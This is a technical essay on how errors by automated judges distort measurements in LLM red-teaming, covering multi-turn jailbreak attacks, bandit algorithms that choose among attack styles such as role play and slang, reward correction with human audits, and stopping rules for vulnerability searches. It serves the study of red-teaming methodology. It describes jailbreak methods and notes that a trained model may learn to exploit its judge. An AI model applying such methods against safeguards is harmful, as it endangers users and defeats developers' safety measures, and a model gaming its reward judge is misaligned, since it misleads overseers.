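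Correcting a per-goal success rate takes per-goal error rates. Let A be the chance that the judge reports a goal as broken when no turn was a genuine severe violation, and B the chance that it reports a goal as unbroken when at least one turn was. If errors are independent, and m of the n turns are genuine severe violations, then

A = 1 − (1 − α)^n

B = β^m × (1 − α)^(n − m)

A rises and B falls as the number of turns grows. B falls because a broken goal goes unreported only if the judge misses every genuine violation and makes no false severe verdict on any other turn.

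How much this matters depends on whether errors repeat. The next table applies the correction to the observed rate of 0.706, with false severe verdicts at 5%, misses at 15%, and one genuine violation in each goal that the attack really breaks:

| Assumption about errors | A | B | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same error repeats throughout a goal | 5% | 15% | 82% |
| Independent, 8 turns per goal | 34% | 10% | 66% |
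| Independent, 24 turns per goal | 71% | 5% | about 0% |

With the same two per-verdict rates, the true success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 82%. More labels on single turns would make α and β more precise but wouldn't narrow that range much. To estimate A and B directly, people would have to read whole conversations, including those that ended in reported failure, and label each goal.

Attacks that continue after a flag can partly avoid this problem. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), two people graded 400 responses that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged. The researchers used the resulting precision to estimate the chance that at least one of a goal's flagged responses was actually harmful. False positives often affected repeated sampling less than a single attempt, because most runs contained several harmful responses. *ATTCK-R* lacks this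 benefit because its attacks stop at the first severe verdict, so each reported success depends on a single verdict.

### The lead over a rival method

The smallest gap that *ATTCK-R* defends is its 0.034 lead over X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack from *X-Teaming* (2025). *ATTCK-R* has an average success rate of 0.706, compared with 0.672 for X-Teaming. The paper considers this lead safe because it exceeds the ±0.025 margin and because the same judge scored every method.

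The HarmBench comparisons showed that a shared judge makes a comparison fair only if its error rates are the same for both attacks. Suppose both attacks have a true success rate of 0.80, and the judge misses 15% of successes in one set of conversations and 20% in the other. By the paper's formula, the reported rates will differ by 0.80 × 0.05, or 0.04, which is more than the whole lead. The published matrix cannot rule this out because it pools all the labelled samples. With 18 misses out of 122, even the overall false-negative rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 22%.

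The lead may also be smaller than stated. The paper's separate scores for the eight open-weight targets average 0.706 for its own method, as reported, but 0.679 for X-Teaming, which is higher than reported. A difference of about three and a half points in the false-negative rate would erase the resulting lead of 0.0275.

Some evidence suggests that a judge's reliability does vary this much between attacks. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five multi-turn attacks, three of which used the same judge, and then counted a success only if two other judges agreed. Against GPT-4o, this lowered the success rates of the three attacks by 9 points (Crescendo), 15 points (X-Teaming) and 21 points (ActorBreaker). Agreement among judges is not a reference label, and the test removes doubtful successes without revealing missed ones. But if false positives vary this much between attacks,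 false negatives probably vary at least somewhat too.

It is unclear whether the two methods shared a judge. *ATTCK-R* says in its error analysis that they did, but its implementation notes say that X-Teaming kept its own GPT-4o judge, which scores from 1 to 5, and that the researchers counted 4 and 5 as severe violations. The confusion matrix does not cover that judge. *X-Teaming* reports that the judge agreed with HarmBench's classifiers 84.5% of the time on average, so its errors could easily account for a five-point difference between the methods. They could also have made the difference look smaller than it is. Only a 5 is a full jailbreak on the original scale, so counting 4s may have inflated X-Teaming's results, in which case the true lead over it is larger.

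Judge errors are less likely to explain the larger gaps. The method leads GALA, an earlier attack that used the same judge, by 0.098. To erase that lead, the judge's false-negative rate would have to differ by about 12 percentage points between the two attacks.

### What a wrong verdict does to the next turn

All these calculations take the conversations as given. With different verdicts, though, the attacker model would have written different prompts.

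If the judge marks a harmless answer on the third turn as a violation, the attacker model plans as if it had made progress and may use its remaining turns to build on that answer. If the judge misses a real violation, the attacker model may drop an approach that was working. The system also uses the recorded verdicts to choose where to resume after a failed try. Errors can spread from one goal to another, because the system stores lessons from goals it counts as achieved and uses them in later attacks.

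No correction of the final count accounts for this. The formula observed = α + πJ treats π, the true success rate, as a fixed property of the attack and the target, which the judge measures badly. But when verdicts guide the attack, π also depends on the judge. Suppose an attacker would break 70 goals out of 100 with accurate feedback but breaks 60 with the judge it has. People who read every transcript would correctly count 60, but the transcripts would not show that the attacker could have broken ten more with accurate feedback.

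The effect can be large, at least when the errors are deliberate. In *D-Judge*, Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a defence that rewords a target's responses so that they keep their meaning but look more harmful to the attacker's judge. They measured success on the original responses, so the rewording could not directly distort the final count. The defence cut X-Teaming's success rate against GPT-4o from 73.0% to 17.0%. Part of the drop came from attacks that stopped at a false success. When the attacker carried on past the maximum score, its success rate was 30.8%, so misdirection lowered the rate by about 42 points even without early stopping. Rewording responses to look less harmful also reduced the success rate, to 34.8%, and the average search took 10.4 refinement steps instead of 7.6.

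An ordinary judge would do much less damage, because the defence makes errors frequent and pushes them all in the same direction. In a separate test, it raised a GPT-4o judge's score on 68% of responses. The attacker model also read the reworded text, so both the text and the judge's scores misled it.

### The judge-swap experiment

*ATTCK-R* leaves this effect out of its error model but suggests two ways to study it. People could review complete conversations, or researchers could swap the judge. Reviewing conversations would supply the missing per-goal error rates, but only swapping the judge can show what happens after different verdicts.

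The paper does not give a design for this experiment, but researchers could run the same attacker against the same targets and goals with two different judges. People, or at least a single judge that took no part in either run, would then score both sets of conversations. A difference in the number of genuine successes would be the effect of changing the judge. Each version would need several runs because the attacker model's prompts are partly random, so results vary even with the same judge. Another version that continued after severe verdicts would separate the successes lost to misdirection from those lost to stopping too soon.

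*ATTCK-R* tested two other judges on the same human labels, and either could be used to test how much errors matter when a judge steers the conversation. GPT-4o-mini had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 66%, and Qwen-3-8B had 62%, compared with 86% for the judge the paper chose. If an attacker guided by one of these weaker judges succeeded on as many goals, as counted by humans, as an attacker guided by the chosen judge, then judge errors during the conversation would matter little.

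Gong and colleagues came close to such a test when they ran X-Teaming with three different judges and without their defence. The success rates were 52%, 60% and 65%. Some of that spread may come from how the successes were scored, so it is only weak evidence.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) ran a cleaner swap of judges, outside red teaming, in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. They had language models revise their answers after feedback from a judge, then scored the results without a judge. On a set of factual questions, feedback from a Gemini judge raised the share of correct answers by 1.3 percentage points, while feedback from Claude Haiku 4.5 raised it by 15.7 points. Both judges had the same starting answers and source material.

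Another test used feedback from a judge that could not see the instructions the answers had to follow. The share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73% after one revision and to 68% after three. In a larger single-round test, the revisions broke 331 requirements that the original answers had met. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of these. It had not mentioned the other 146, which the models broke while making changes elsewhere, so counting the judge's false complaints would have missed almost half of the broken requirements.

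## Choosing the next attack with a bandit algorithm: Red-Bandit

A bandit algorithm follows a fixed rule, so the effect of a wrong verdict on it can be calculated. That effect is hard to predict in *ATTCK-R*, where the attacker model can respond to a verdict in any way.

*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) uses a bandit algorithm to choose among ten attack styles, including slang, role play and historical scenarios. Each style has its own small add-on to a language model, Mistral 7B, trained to rewrite harmful requests in that style. The algorithm picks a style, the matching add-on writes a prompt, and the target model answers. A small version of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, then marks the answer safe or unsafe. The style earns a reward of 1 if the answer is marked unsafe and 0 otherwise.

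A larger Llama Guard had already rewarded the add-ons during training for writing prompts that it classified as unsafe, so the same family of judges shaped both the prompts and the choice among them.

### How the algorithm picks a style

Ziakas and colleagues tried two rules. The simpler one, ε-greedy, uses the style with the best record so far nine times out of ten, and otherwise picks a style at random. The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, has three steps:

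1. Try every style once.
2. Give each style an index equal to its observed success rate plus √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of attempts so far and n is the number made in that style.
3. Make the next attempt in the style with the highest index, record the verdict, and return to step 2.

The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as a style gets more attempts and grows slowly while the style waits. Here is an invented example with three styles after 30 attempts:

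| Style | Attempts | Flagged | Observed rate | Bonus | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 15 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1.07 |
| Slang | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 1.12 |
| Historical scenario | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.17 | 1.37 |

The next attempt goes to the historical scenario. It has the worst record, but five attempts are too few to rule it out.

The bonus stays large for a long time. Red-Bandit's main test allowed ten attempts at each of 104 harmful requests, or about 1,040 attempts per target. If UCB spread them evenly over ten styles, each style's bonus would still be 0.37 at the end.

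In that test, when UCB chose the styles, at least one of the ten attempts succeeded on 99% of requests to Llama 2 7B and 93% of requests to GPT-4o. These figures come from a judge that checked only for refusal phrases. On HarmBench, with 20 attempts per request and the HarmBench classifier as judge, the rates for six open models ranged from 71% to 95%.

### Equal error rates make the search slower

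If the judge has the same α and β for every style, a true gap of Δ between two styles appears as JΔ, as with two targets on HarmBench. The number of attempts needed to tell two rates apart is roughly proportional to one over the gap squared, so judge errors multiply it by about 1/J², which is 1.8 at J = 0.75 and 4 at J = 0.5.

Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann (2017), in *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy*, proved a version of this. They studied recommender systems whose users randomly falsify some of their feedback to protect their privacy. They measured an algorithm by its *regret*, which in red teaming would be the expected number of genuine successes lost by not using the best style every time. For their algorithms, the regret after T attempts is at most

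Σ 2 ln T / (Δ J²)

plus a smaller term, where the sum runs over all the styles except the best one. The regret grows with the logarithm of T, so the loss per attempt falls towards zero.

When successes are rare, judge errors increase the number of attempts needed by more than a factor of 1/J², because false positives also make the counts noisier. If two styles succeed 5% and 10% of the time, testers with a perfect judge need about 430 attempts in each style for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With the judge from the first example (α = 0.10, β = 0.15), they need about 1,470, which is 3.4 times as many, although 1/J² is only 1.8. A sharper form of the bound from Gajane and colleagues gives a similar factor, 3.2. Red-Bandit's 1,040 attempts, divided among ten styles, could not reliably separate styles this close even with a perfect judge.

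### Unequal error rates send it to the wrong style

Now let the false-positive rate differ between styles. Style A succeeds on 20% of attempts, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of its failures. Style B succeeds on only 10%, but it draws rambling replies, and the judge wrongly flags 25% of its failures. The judge misses 15% of genuine successes in both. The observed rates are

A: 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 21%

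B: 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 31%

The algorithm settles on B, and each attempt there instead of in A costs a tenth of a genuine success on average. UCB does go back to A from time to time, but every return confirms that A earns fewer flags. One can estimate how UCB would divide its attempts by finding the split at which the two indices are equal:

| Attempts | Genuine successes lost, perfect judge | Lost, α = 0.05 for both styles | Lost, α = 0.05 for A and 0.25 for B |
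|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25 | 29 | 75 |
| 10,000 | 88 | 117 | 912 |
| 100,000 | 173 | 253 | 9,827 |

In the middle columns, making a campaign 100 times as long multiplies the number of lost successes by seven to nine. In the last column, the loss grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts.

B overtakes A once the judge's false-positive rate on B passes 14%, which is within the 0.6% to 22% range that audits of the HarmBench classifier found on different sets of responses. Because most attempts fail, the false-negative rate has to be much higher to have the same effect. If the false-positive rate were 5% for both styles, the judge would have to miss more than 55% of A's successes before B looked better.

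### Did Red-Bandit exploit its judge?

Ziakas and colleagues argue that the system did not merely learn to fool Llama Guard. Their final scores came from keyword matching and the HarmBench classifier, neither of which had supplied any rewards. They reason that a system that had only learned to fool Llama Guard would have failed under these independent judges.

This rules out the worst case, in which nearly all of the flagged answers are worthless, but it is much weaker evidence that the rewards led the algorithm to the best attacks. Suppose a bandit has settled on style B from the example. With ten attempts per request and a perfect final judge, it would still score 65%, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65. Choosing between A and B at random would score 80%, and using only A would score 89%.

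The independent judges also make errors. An answer that Llama Guard wrongly counts as a success probably contains no refusal phrase, so keyword matching will count it too. The HarmBench classifier is a better check, but its false positives add up over 20 attempts, as in Best-of-N sampling. At α = 0.6%, if errors were independent across attempts, the classifier would record at least one false success on 11% of requests to a target that never complied.

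A better test is to compare the bandit with random choice, as Ziakas and colleagues did on Llama 3.1 8B, counting one attempt per request. With the trained add-ons, choosing styles at random succeeded on 55.8% of requests and the ε-greedy bandit on 58.7%, a difference of three requests out of 104. Without the training, the bandit's advantage was 12 percentage points. Both comparisons used keyword matching to judge success, so even the larger gain might shrink under a stricter judge.

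According to its appendix, Red-Bandit rejected GPT-4o as an evaluator because the model often labeled successful attacks safe when the answer had a harmless-looking style. Red-Bandit does not report whether Llama Guard has the same weakness, and gives no error rates by style. Its one printed example is debatable. Asked a hypothetical question about stealing cars, the target recommends defining the scope of the analysis, gathering data and looking for patterns. Someone looking for usable instructions could reasonably agree with GPT-4o that this answer is safe.

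Ziakas and colleagues also present the bandit as a diagnostic tool, since the styles it uses most should reveal where a target is weakest. Their two rules often give different diagnoses:

| Target | Most-used style under UCB | Most-used style under ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hypotheticals (17%) | Hypotheticals (76%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Historical scenarios (35%) | Uncommon dialects (71%) |
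| GPT-4o mini | Historical scenarios (23%) | Uncommon dialects (46%) |
| GPT-4o | Historical scenarios (24%) | Slang (46%) |

On GPT-4o, ε-greedy used slang in nearly half of its attempts, while UCB used it in 7%, making it one of UCB's least-used styles. Judge bias is unlikely to explain the difference, because both rules used the same judge. More likely, slang happened to succeed early under ε-greedy, which then kept choosing it. To decide which weakness to fix first, a tester would need each style's success rate, measured over enough attempts to be reliable, and not just how often the algorithm chose it.

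### Larger menus of attacks

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) replaced the ten styles with combinations of about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 jailbreak tactics from WildTeaming, which had paired them at random. There are too many combinations to try in one campaign, so a small neural network predicts the reward of an untried combination from its similarity to others. The system chooses what to try next by *Thompson sampling*. For each of 500 random candidates, it draws a value from the network's range of plausible rewards, then tries the candidate with the highest value.

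The judge was Llama Guard 2. It flagged these shares of 10,000 attempts on each target:

| Target | Random combinations | Bandit set to explore | Bandit set to exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25% | 36% | 57% |
| Llama 3 70B | 9% | 16% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% | 25% | 56% |

On Llama 3 70B, false positives can make up at most 9% of the random attempts, because the judge flagged only 9% of them. That limit does not apply to the 45% flagged when the network chose the attacks, because when the judge wrongly flags one combination, the network raises its predictions for similar ones. The system never reuses a combination that was counted as a success, but it can try similar ones.

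Zymet and colleagues also trained the bandit on one target and used it on another without retraining. A bandit trained on Mistral 7B reached an attack success rate of 18% or 25% on Llama 3 70B, depending on its setting. They conclude that it had learned general vulnerabilities, and they may be right. But Llama Guard 2 judged both targets, so the bandit could also have learned to elicit answers that this judge wrongly flags, which would transfer too.

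The Red-Bandit paper acknowledges that Llama Guard 2 may have flagged harmless responses and missed harmful ones, and it reports a separate test judged by the HarmBench classifier. In that test, the trained bandit had up to 150 attempts per request, stopping at the first flag, and succeeded on 100% of requests to Mistral 7B and 93% of those to Llama 3 70B. Changing the judge guards against tricks that work only on Llama Guard 2. But the false success rate, calculated above as 11% for 20 attempts, would rise to 59% with 150.

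*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) returns to a short list of attacks, choosing among 30 published ones with a limit of five attempts per request. Its Thompson sampling starts from each attack's past success rate and updates after every request. On GPT-5.2, a fixed ranking by past success broke 36% of requests on the first attempt, and Thompson sampling broke 43%. After five attempts the two were almost level, at 77% and 78%. Feedback helped more when a safety filter, Llama Guard, screened the exchanges and made the old ranking obsolete. The fixed ranking then broke 19% of requests within five attempts, and Thompson sampling broke 25%. Feedback also helped when there was no past record. In that case, Thompson sampling broke 40% of requests on the first attempt, compared with 5% for a random order.

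Exploration can also lower the success rate. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the fixed ranking's first choice succeeded on 92% of requests, and this fell to 86% when Thompson sampling tried other attacks. Changing the order of the requests moved Thompson sampling's five-attempt rate by two to eight points. The paper does not say which judge decided whether an attack had succeeded, so readers cannot tell whether the algorithm learned which attacks work best on GPT-5.2 or which ones the judge tends to mark as successful.

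### Random and systematic errors

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) found that training a language model can tolerate some wrong rewards, which might suggest that judge errors matter little here. The study trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short programs, with rewards from tests of the code, and reversed some of the rewards at random. With up to 20% reversed, the average score stayed within one percentage point of training with correct rewards. At 30% it was about two points lower. The confidence intervals allow for larger losses in both cases. At 40% the score fell substantially.

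By the same algebra as for the bandit, reversing rewards with probability p multiplies the expected learning signal by 1 − 2p, before some technical adjustments in the training method. The signal gets weaker but still points in the right direction. For a judge with α = β = p, 1 − 2p equals J.

These results come from a mild kind of error, in which the rewards for all the sampled answers to a problem are reversed together. Another test reversed the reward for each answer separately, which is closer to a judge that errs on one response at a time. At a 10% error rate, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864 in this test and to 0.891 with the milder error, though the 0.864 is based on two training runs.

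Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the score then fell to 0.652 while the judge's own scores kept rising. This would be expected if the model was learning to exploit its judge, but each judge had only one run and the design cannot prove it. The smaller judge recognised over 90% of correct results, so its main fault was accepting wrong ones. Plesner and colleagues say they have not shown that training is robust to persistent bias, because they drew their artificial errors afresh each time.

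The example with styles A and B shows the difference between random and systematic errors. The judge's false-positive rates were 5% for A and 25% for B, an average of 15%. A judge with a 15% rate for both styles would report 29% for A and 22% for B, and the bandit would correctly settle on A. Because both judges average 15%, the average error rate does not show which kind of judge one has.

### Correcting the rewards

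Testers who know the error rates for each style can undo them. Gajane and colleagues' algorithms convert each option's observed rate into an estimate of the true one before choosing:

A: (0.21 − 0.05)/0.80 = 20%

B: (0.31 − 0.25)/0.60 = 10%

Their guarantee of logarithmic regret holds even when the error rates differ between options, provided that the algorithm knows the rates and no option has a J of zero. In their privacy application, the designers choose the error rates, but a red team has to estimate them fairly accurately. A team that estimated B's false-positive rate at less than 17.5% would still rank B first.

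No amount of judge data can replace those estimates. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves this for choosing the best of several chatbots or support procedures with a language-model judge. For any method that uses only the judge's scores, there are two situations with identical scores but different best options, and the method is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them. Flag rates of 21% and 31% could mean that B is the better style or that the judge flags it too often.

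Human review can also mislead if reviewers pick cases by the judge's scores and then average the results. Suppose reviewers read only flagged answers. For style A, 81% of these are genuine successes. A third style that succeeds on 10% of attempts and never produces a false positive would score 100%, so it would look better than A even though it succeeds half as often.

Their solution is to review each answer with a known probability r, which may depend on the judge's score but must never be zero, and to weight the results accordingly:

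estimated rate = average verdict + average of (label − verdict)/r over all attempts, counting zero where nobody reviewed the answer

In 1,000 attempts with style B, the judge flags 310 as successes. If people review a random tenth of all the attempts, they will find about 22 or 23 false positives and one or two missed successes. Each error they find represents ten in the full set, so the correction is about −225 + 15 = −210, which lowers the estimate from 31% to the true 10%. Reviewing a larger share of the answers where the judge is least reliable, and fewer of the others, gives a more precise estimate for the same number of labels.

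Ao and colleagues build this estimate into an algorithm that repeatedly compares the leading option with its closest challenger. On a task of classifying support tickets, it found the best model in all 40 trials and cut the cost of human review by 90%. Nobody seems to have tried it with attack styles, but choosing among them is the same kind of problem. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) also finds that random audits keep the statistics valid when judges are biased or share their errors, and that judge quality affects only efficiency.

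A poor judge can still make the estimate less precise than using no judge. When humans review a random 100 of 1,000 attempts, the corrected estimate for style B has a standard error of about five percentage points, compared with three for the human labels alone. For style A, where the judge is better, the correction lowers the standard error from four points to three.

Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards*, avoid this by letting the data decide how much weight the automated scores, or *surrogate rewards*, should get. In red teaming terms, their estimate for a style would be

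average human label − λ × (average verdict on those attempts − average verdict on a large pool of saved answers)

A judge that flags too much does so on both sides of the subtraction, so the bias cancels, however large it is. The weight λ depends on how strongly verdicts and labels correlate, so it is near zero for a useless judge. Ji and colleagues prove that, if true rewards and surrogate scores follow a joint normal distribution, using the scores never worsens their bound on regret and improves it whenever the scores correlate with the true rewards for an inferior option. A second version relaxes the normality assumption by making decisions in batches. But their algorithm requires the true reward for every attempt, so a red team could use it only in a campaign small enough for people to label everything.

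### How much verification is enough

*Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) considers an adversary who can change any reward the algorithm sees. A good bandit algorithm tries an option that looks bad only about log T times in T rounds, so the adversary can keep it away from the best option almost indefinitely by falsifying just those few rewards.

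It can also be enough to verify only a small share of the rewards. One of their methods verifies every reward until it has identified the best option with high confidence, then uses that option for the rest of the campaign, ignoring later rewards. This restores logarithmic regret against any adversary. The method verifies on the order of ln T/Δ² rewards for each inferior option, and they prove that any method needs at least about log T verified rewards.

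For styles A and B, where Δ is 0.10, ln T/Δ² is about 920 for a campaign of 10,000 attempts and 1,150 for one of 100,000. A campaign ten times as long needs only a quarter more labels, but even 920 would take a lot of reading. Many of those labels would go to telling apart styles with similar success rates, where picking the worse one loses few successful attacks. Rangi and colleagues also show that if the number of verified rewards is capped, the worst-case regret is at least a constant times T√(K/B), where B is the cap and K is the number of options. Halving that bound therefore takes four times as many labels.

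These results are best read as a worst-case limit, because an ordinary judge is not an adversary and its verdicts usually contain some information. When a judge is often right, the weighted reviews of Ao and colleagues use it more efficiently. With either approach, testers have to use some labels on every style, even those that look unpromising, because a style will look that way if the judge misses most of its successes.

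### Success rates from an adaptive campaign

Even with a perfect judge, the success rates that a bandit records are biased estimates. Suppose a style truly succeeds 20% of the time. The algorithm tries it ten times, drops it if fewer than two attempts succeed, and otherwise tries it 90 more times. The style has a 38% chance of being dropped, which leaves its recorded rate at 0% or 10%. If it is kept after a lucky start, the later attempts bring its recorded rate back toward 20%. Over many such campaigns, its recorded rate averages 15.7%.

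UCB and Thompson sampling are less abrupt, but they also stop collecting evidence about a style mainly when its record is poor, so they can underestimate its success rate. The top style's measured rate can be too high. If ten styles all succeed 20% of the time and each gets 100 attempts, the highest measured rate will be about 26% on average.

The success rate of the whole campaign also depends on how the algorithm divided its attempts. With a perfect judge and 10,000 attempts, styles A and B would give a rate of 15% if testers divided the attempts equally and about 19% if UCB divided them, even though the target is equally vulnerable in both cases. The rise from 9% to 45% on Llama 3 70B likewise reflects how well the bandit searched, together with any judge errors, and is not evidence that the model changed.

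Ordinary confidence intervals do not account for any of this, because they assume a sample size that does not depend on the results. Ao and colleagues use wider intervals that remain valid however the algorithm allocates its attempts and whenever it stops. A simpler remedy is to finish with a fixed number of fresh attempts in each style and calculate the rates from those alone. ε-greedy already provides part of such a sample, because it picks a style at random in a tenth of its attempts, regardless of earlier results. If the software records which attempts were random, their verdicts give an estimate for each style without the allocation bias, though a campaign the size of Red-Bandit's would have only about ten such attempts per style.

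## Stopping at a quota or when findings become rare: the ARES search

Some red teams want many failures, usually to retrain the target on them, and have to decide how many are enough. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sets the number in advance, ending its search when it has collected 4,000 vulnerabilities or made 15,000 attempts, whichever comes first.

A single wrong verdict hardly affects such a search, whereas in Best-of-N sampling it can end the sampling for a goal. The judge's average error rates matter more because they determine how many of the 4,000 findings are genuine and whether the search reaches that number.

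### What ARES counts as a vulnerability

ARES tests two models together. One is the target, a small Qwen model. The other is the reward model used to train it, which scores responses so that the target learns to produce the kind that score well. For each attempt, an attacker model writes a harmful request and two sample answers to it, one harmful and one safe. ARES then makes two checks:

1. The target answers the request, and a judge scores the answer from 0 (safe) to 5. Any score above 0 counts as unsafe.
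2. The reward model scores the two sample answers. It fails if it gives the harmful one a high score.

ARES classifies an attempt as a vulnerability if the target, the reward model, or both fail. An attempt can therefore count even if the target refused. The threshold for a target failure is also low, since a score of 1 covers vague answers with no usable guidance.

The discovery rate on the original models was 63.5%, so the search would fill its quota in about 6,300 attempts. When Liang and colleagues retrained both models on the findings and ran the search again, the rate was 4.3%. At that rate, filling the quota would take 93,000 attempts, so under the same limits the search would stop at 15,000 attempts with about 645 findings.

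To check the judge, three security researchers labelled 100 randomly chosen responses. They agreed with all of its "safe" verdicts and 96% of its "unsafe" ones. The 96% is the judge's precision, whereas α is the share of harmless responses that it flags. If the judge flagged about 63 of the 100, in line with the discovery rate, two or three of those flags were false. Adding these to the 37 responses it passed gives about 39 harmless responses, which makes α roughly 6%. An estimate based on two or three responses could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

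### What the quota delivers

Suppose the judge has α = 0.10 and β = 0.15, as in the first example, and only failures of the target count. If 30% of attempts succeed, the judge flags 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.75, or 32.5% of them. It takes about 12,300 attempts to collect 4,000 flags, of which some 3,140 are genuine. With other base rates:

| True success rate (π) | What ends the search | Attempts | Genuine findings | False findings |
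|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Quota | 7,270 | 3,710 | 290 |
| 30% | Quota | 12,310 | 3,140 | 860 |
| 5% | Attempt limit | 15,000 | 640 | 1,430 |
| 0% | Attempt limit | 15,000 | 0 | 1,500 |

The search reaches its quota before its attempt limit only if the judge flags more than 4,000 of 15,000 attempts (26.7%). With these error rates, that requires a true success rate above 22%. Below that rate, the search stops at the limit, and most of its findings are false once the true rate drops below about 10%. If the target never failed, the search would still report 1,500 false vulnerabilities.

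False positives also make the search finish sooner. At π = 0.30, the search would need 13,330 attempts to fill the quota with a perfect judge. If α were 0.30 instead of 0.10, it would need only 8,600, but about 1,800 of its 4,000 findings would be false. Comparing red teaming tools by how quickly they collect a given number of successes therefore favours the ones with lenient judges.

A team that needs 4,000 genuine findings can set its quota of flags by dividing 4,000 by the judge's precision. At π = 0.30 the precision is 78%, so the quota is about 5,100 flags. Reaching it would take 15,700 attempts, slightly more than ARES allows.

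The effect of a false finding depends on how ARES uses it. ARES retrains the target on the requests that made it fail, and the repaired reward model scores the new answers. A false finding at this step mostly wastes some training. But when both the target and the reward model appear to fail, ARES adds the target's answer to the reward model's training data as an example of a bad response. If the answer was harmless, this trains the reward model to penalise harmless answers. The share of harmless requests that the target wrongly refused did rise during the repair, from 7% to 10%, but safety training often has this effect even when the labels are right.

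### Is one more attempt worth its cost?

A search with a quota stops at a set number of findings, whether or not it is still productive. In Liang and colleagues' results, training on the first 2,000 findings raised the share of HarmBench responses rated safe from 75% to 91%. The next 2,000 raised it only to 95%, although finding them may have taken about as much effort.

Optimal stopping theory offers a rule that weighs the two. After each attempt, compare stopping now with making exactly one more attempt and then stopping. If the extra attempt is worth more than it costs, make it, and otherwise stop. The statistician Thomas Ferguson's textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* calls this the *one-stage look-ahead rule*. The chapter applies it to proofreading, where the rule is to stop when

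expected misprints found in the next reading ≤ cost of a reading / cost of a missed misprint

For red teaming, let an attempt cost c, a genuine finding be worth v, and a human review of a flagged response cost r. A finding has value only after review. An attempt yields a genuine, flagged success with probability π(1 − β) and a flag of any kind with probability α + πJ, so it is worth making if

v π(1 − β) > c + r(α + πJ)

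Solving for π gives the break-even base rate:

π* = (c + rα) / [v(1 − β) − rJ]

Suppose an attempt costs $0.10 and a genuine finding is worth $100. If review is free, α drops out of the formula, and the search pays for itself down to a base rate of 0.10/85, or about 0.12%. If each review costs $5, the break-even rate is 0.60/81.25, or about 0.74%, which is about six times as high. At that rate, each genuine finding takes about 159 attempts, which cost $16 in total, and 17 reviews, which cost $84 in total.

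Since most of the money goes on reading false positives, a lower α saves the most:

| Change, with review at $5 | Break-even base rate |
|---|---|
| None (α = 0.10, β = 0.15) | 0.74% |
| Attempts cost half as much | 0.68% |
| The judge catches every success (β = 0) | 0.63% |
| The judge makes half as many false positives (α = 0.05) | 0.43% |

The dollar value of a finding is harder to estimate than this calculation implies, because a hundred versions of the same jailbreak may be worth little more than one, and a single severe failure could be worth far more than $100.

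### When looking one step ahead is enough

The rule can err only by stopping too early. If one more attempt is worth making, continuing is right, because making that attempt and then stopping is better than stopping now. But even when one more attempt isn't worth making on its own, a longer series might be.

*A Martingale System Theorem and Applications* (Chow and Robbins, 1961) introduced the condition that excludes this possibility. A problem is *monotone* if, once the rule's stopping condition is met, it stays met whatever happens next. With a constant cost and value, this holds when the expected yield of the next attempt can only fall.

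The proof works backwards from the last permitted attempt. Just before that attempt, only one step remains, so the rule is exactly right. Suppose the rule's condition for stopping is met one attempt earlier. In a monotone problem, it will also be met before the final attempt, so continuing can gain only the next attempt's yield, which doesn't cover its cost. The same reasoning applies at every earlier point. The proof needs extra conditions for a campaign with no limit, but ARES has a limit of 15,000.

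Software testers have used this kind of rule for decades. Dalal and Mallows derived an optimal time to stop testing in 1988, and *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016), a later note with the same title as their paper, works through an example. A simulated program has 1,250 bugs, and each bug found before release saves a fifth of the cost of a day's testing, so a day of testing is worth paying for if it finds at least five. Testing stops after 82 days, with 989 bugs found and an estimated 261 left, because finding the rest would cost more than it saved. *Optimal stopping in software testing* (2003) derives a one-step rule for programs that developers modify as they test.

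In these models each bug can be found only once, so fewer remain as testing continues. When a red team counts every successful attempt, successes need not become rarer, because the same weakness can produce them indefinitely. Counting only new kinds of failure makes red teaming more like the software case. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) prove in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* that if testers draw tasks from a fixed distribution, the probability that the next task reveals a new kind of failure never rises. If the set of possible outputs is also countable, that probability approaches zero.

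Even then, testers don't know this probability, and their estimate of it can rise. A search that seemed finished may turn up a new kind of failure, which suggests there are others. The one-step rule is guaranteed to be optimal only if the estimate cannot rise.

For example, suppose an untried style of attack has a 0.5% chance of being one that succeeds on 10% of attempts, and otherwise never works. With free review and a perfect judge, the first attempt is worth 0.005 × 0.10 × $100, or 5 cents, and costs 10 cents, so a team following the rule would not make it. But 20 attempts would cost at most $2 and, if the style works, would have an 88% chance of revealing it. If the team could then make another 1,000 attempts in that style, with each success producing a different finding, it would gain about $9,900. The plan's expected profit is therefore roughly $40.

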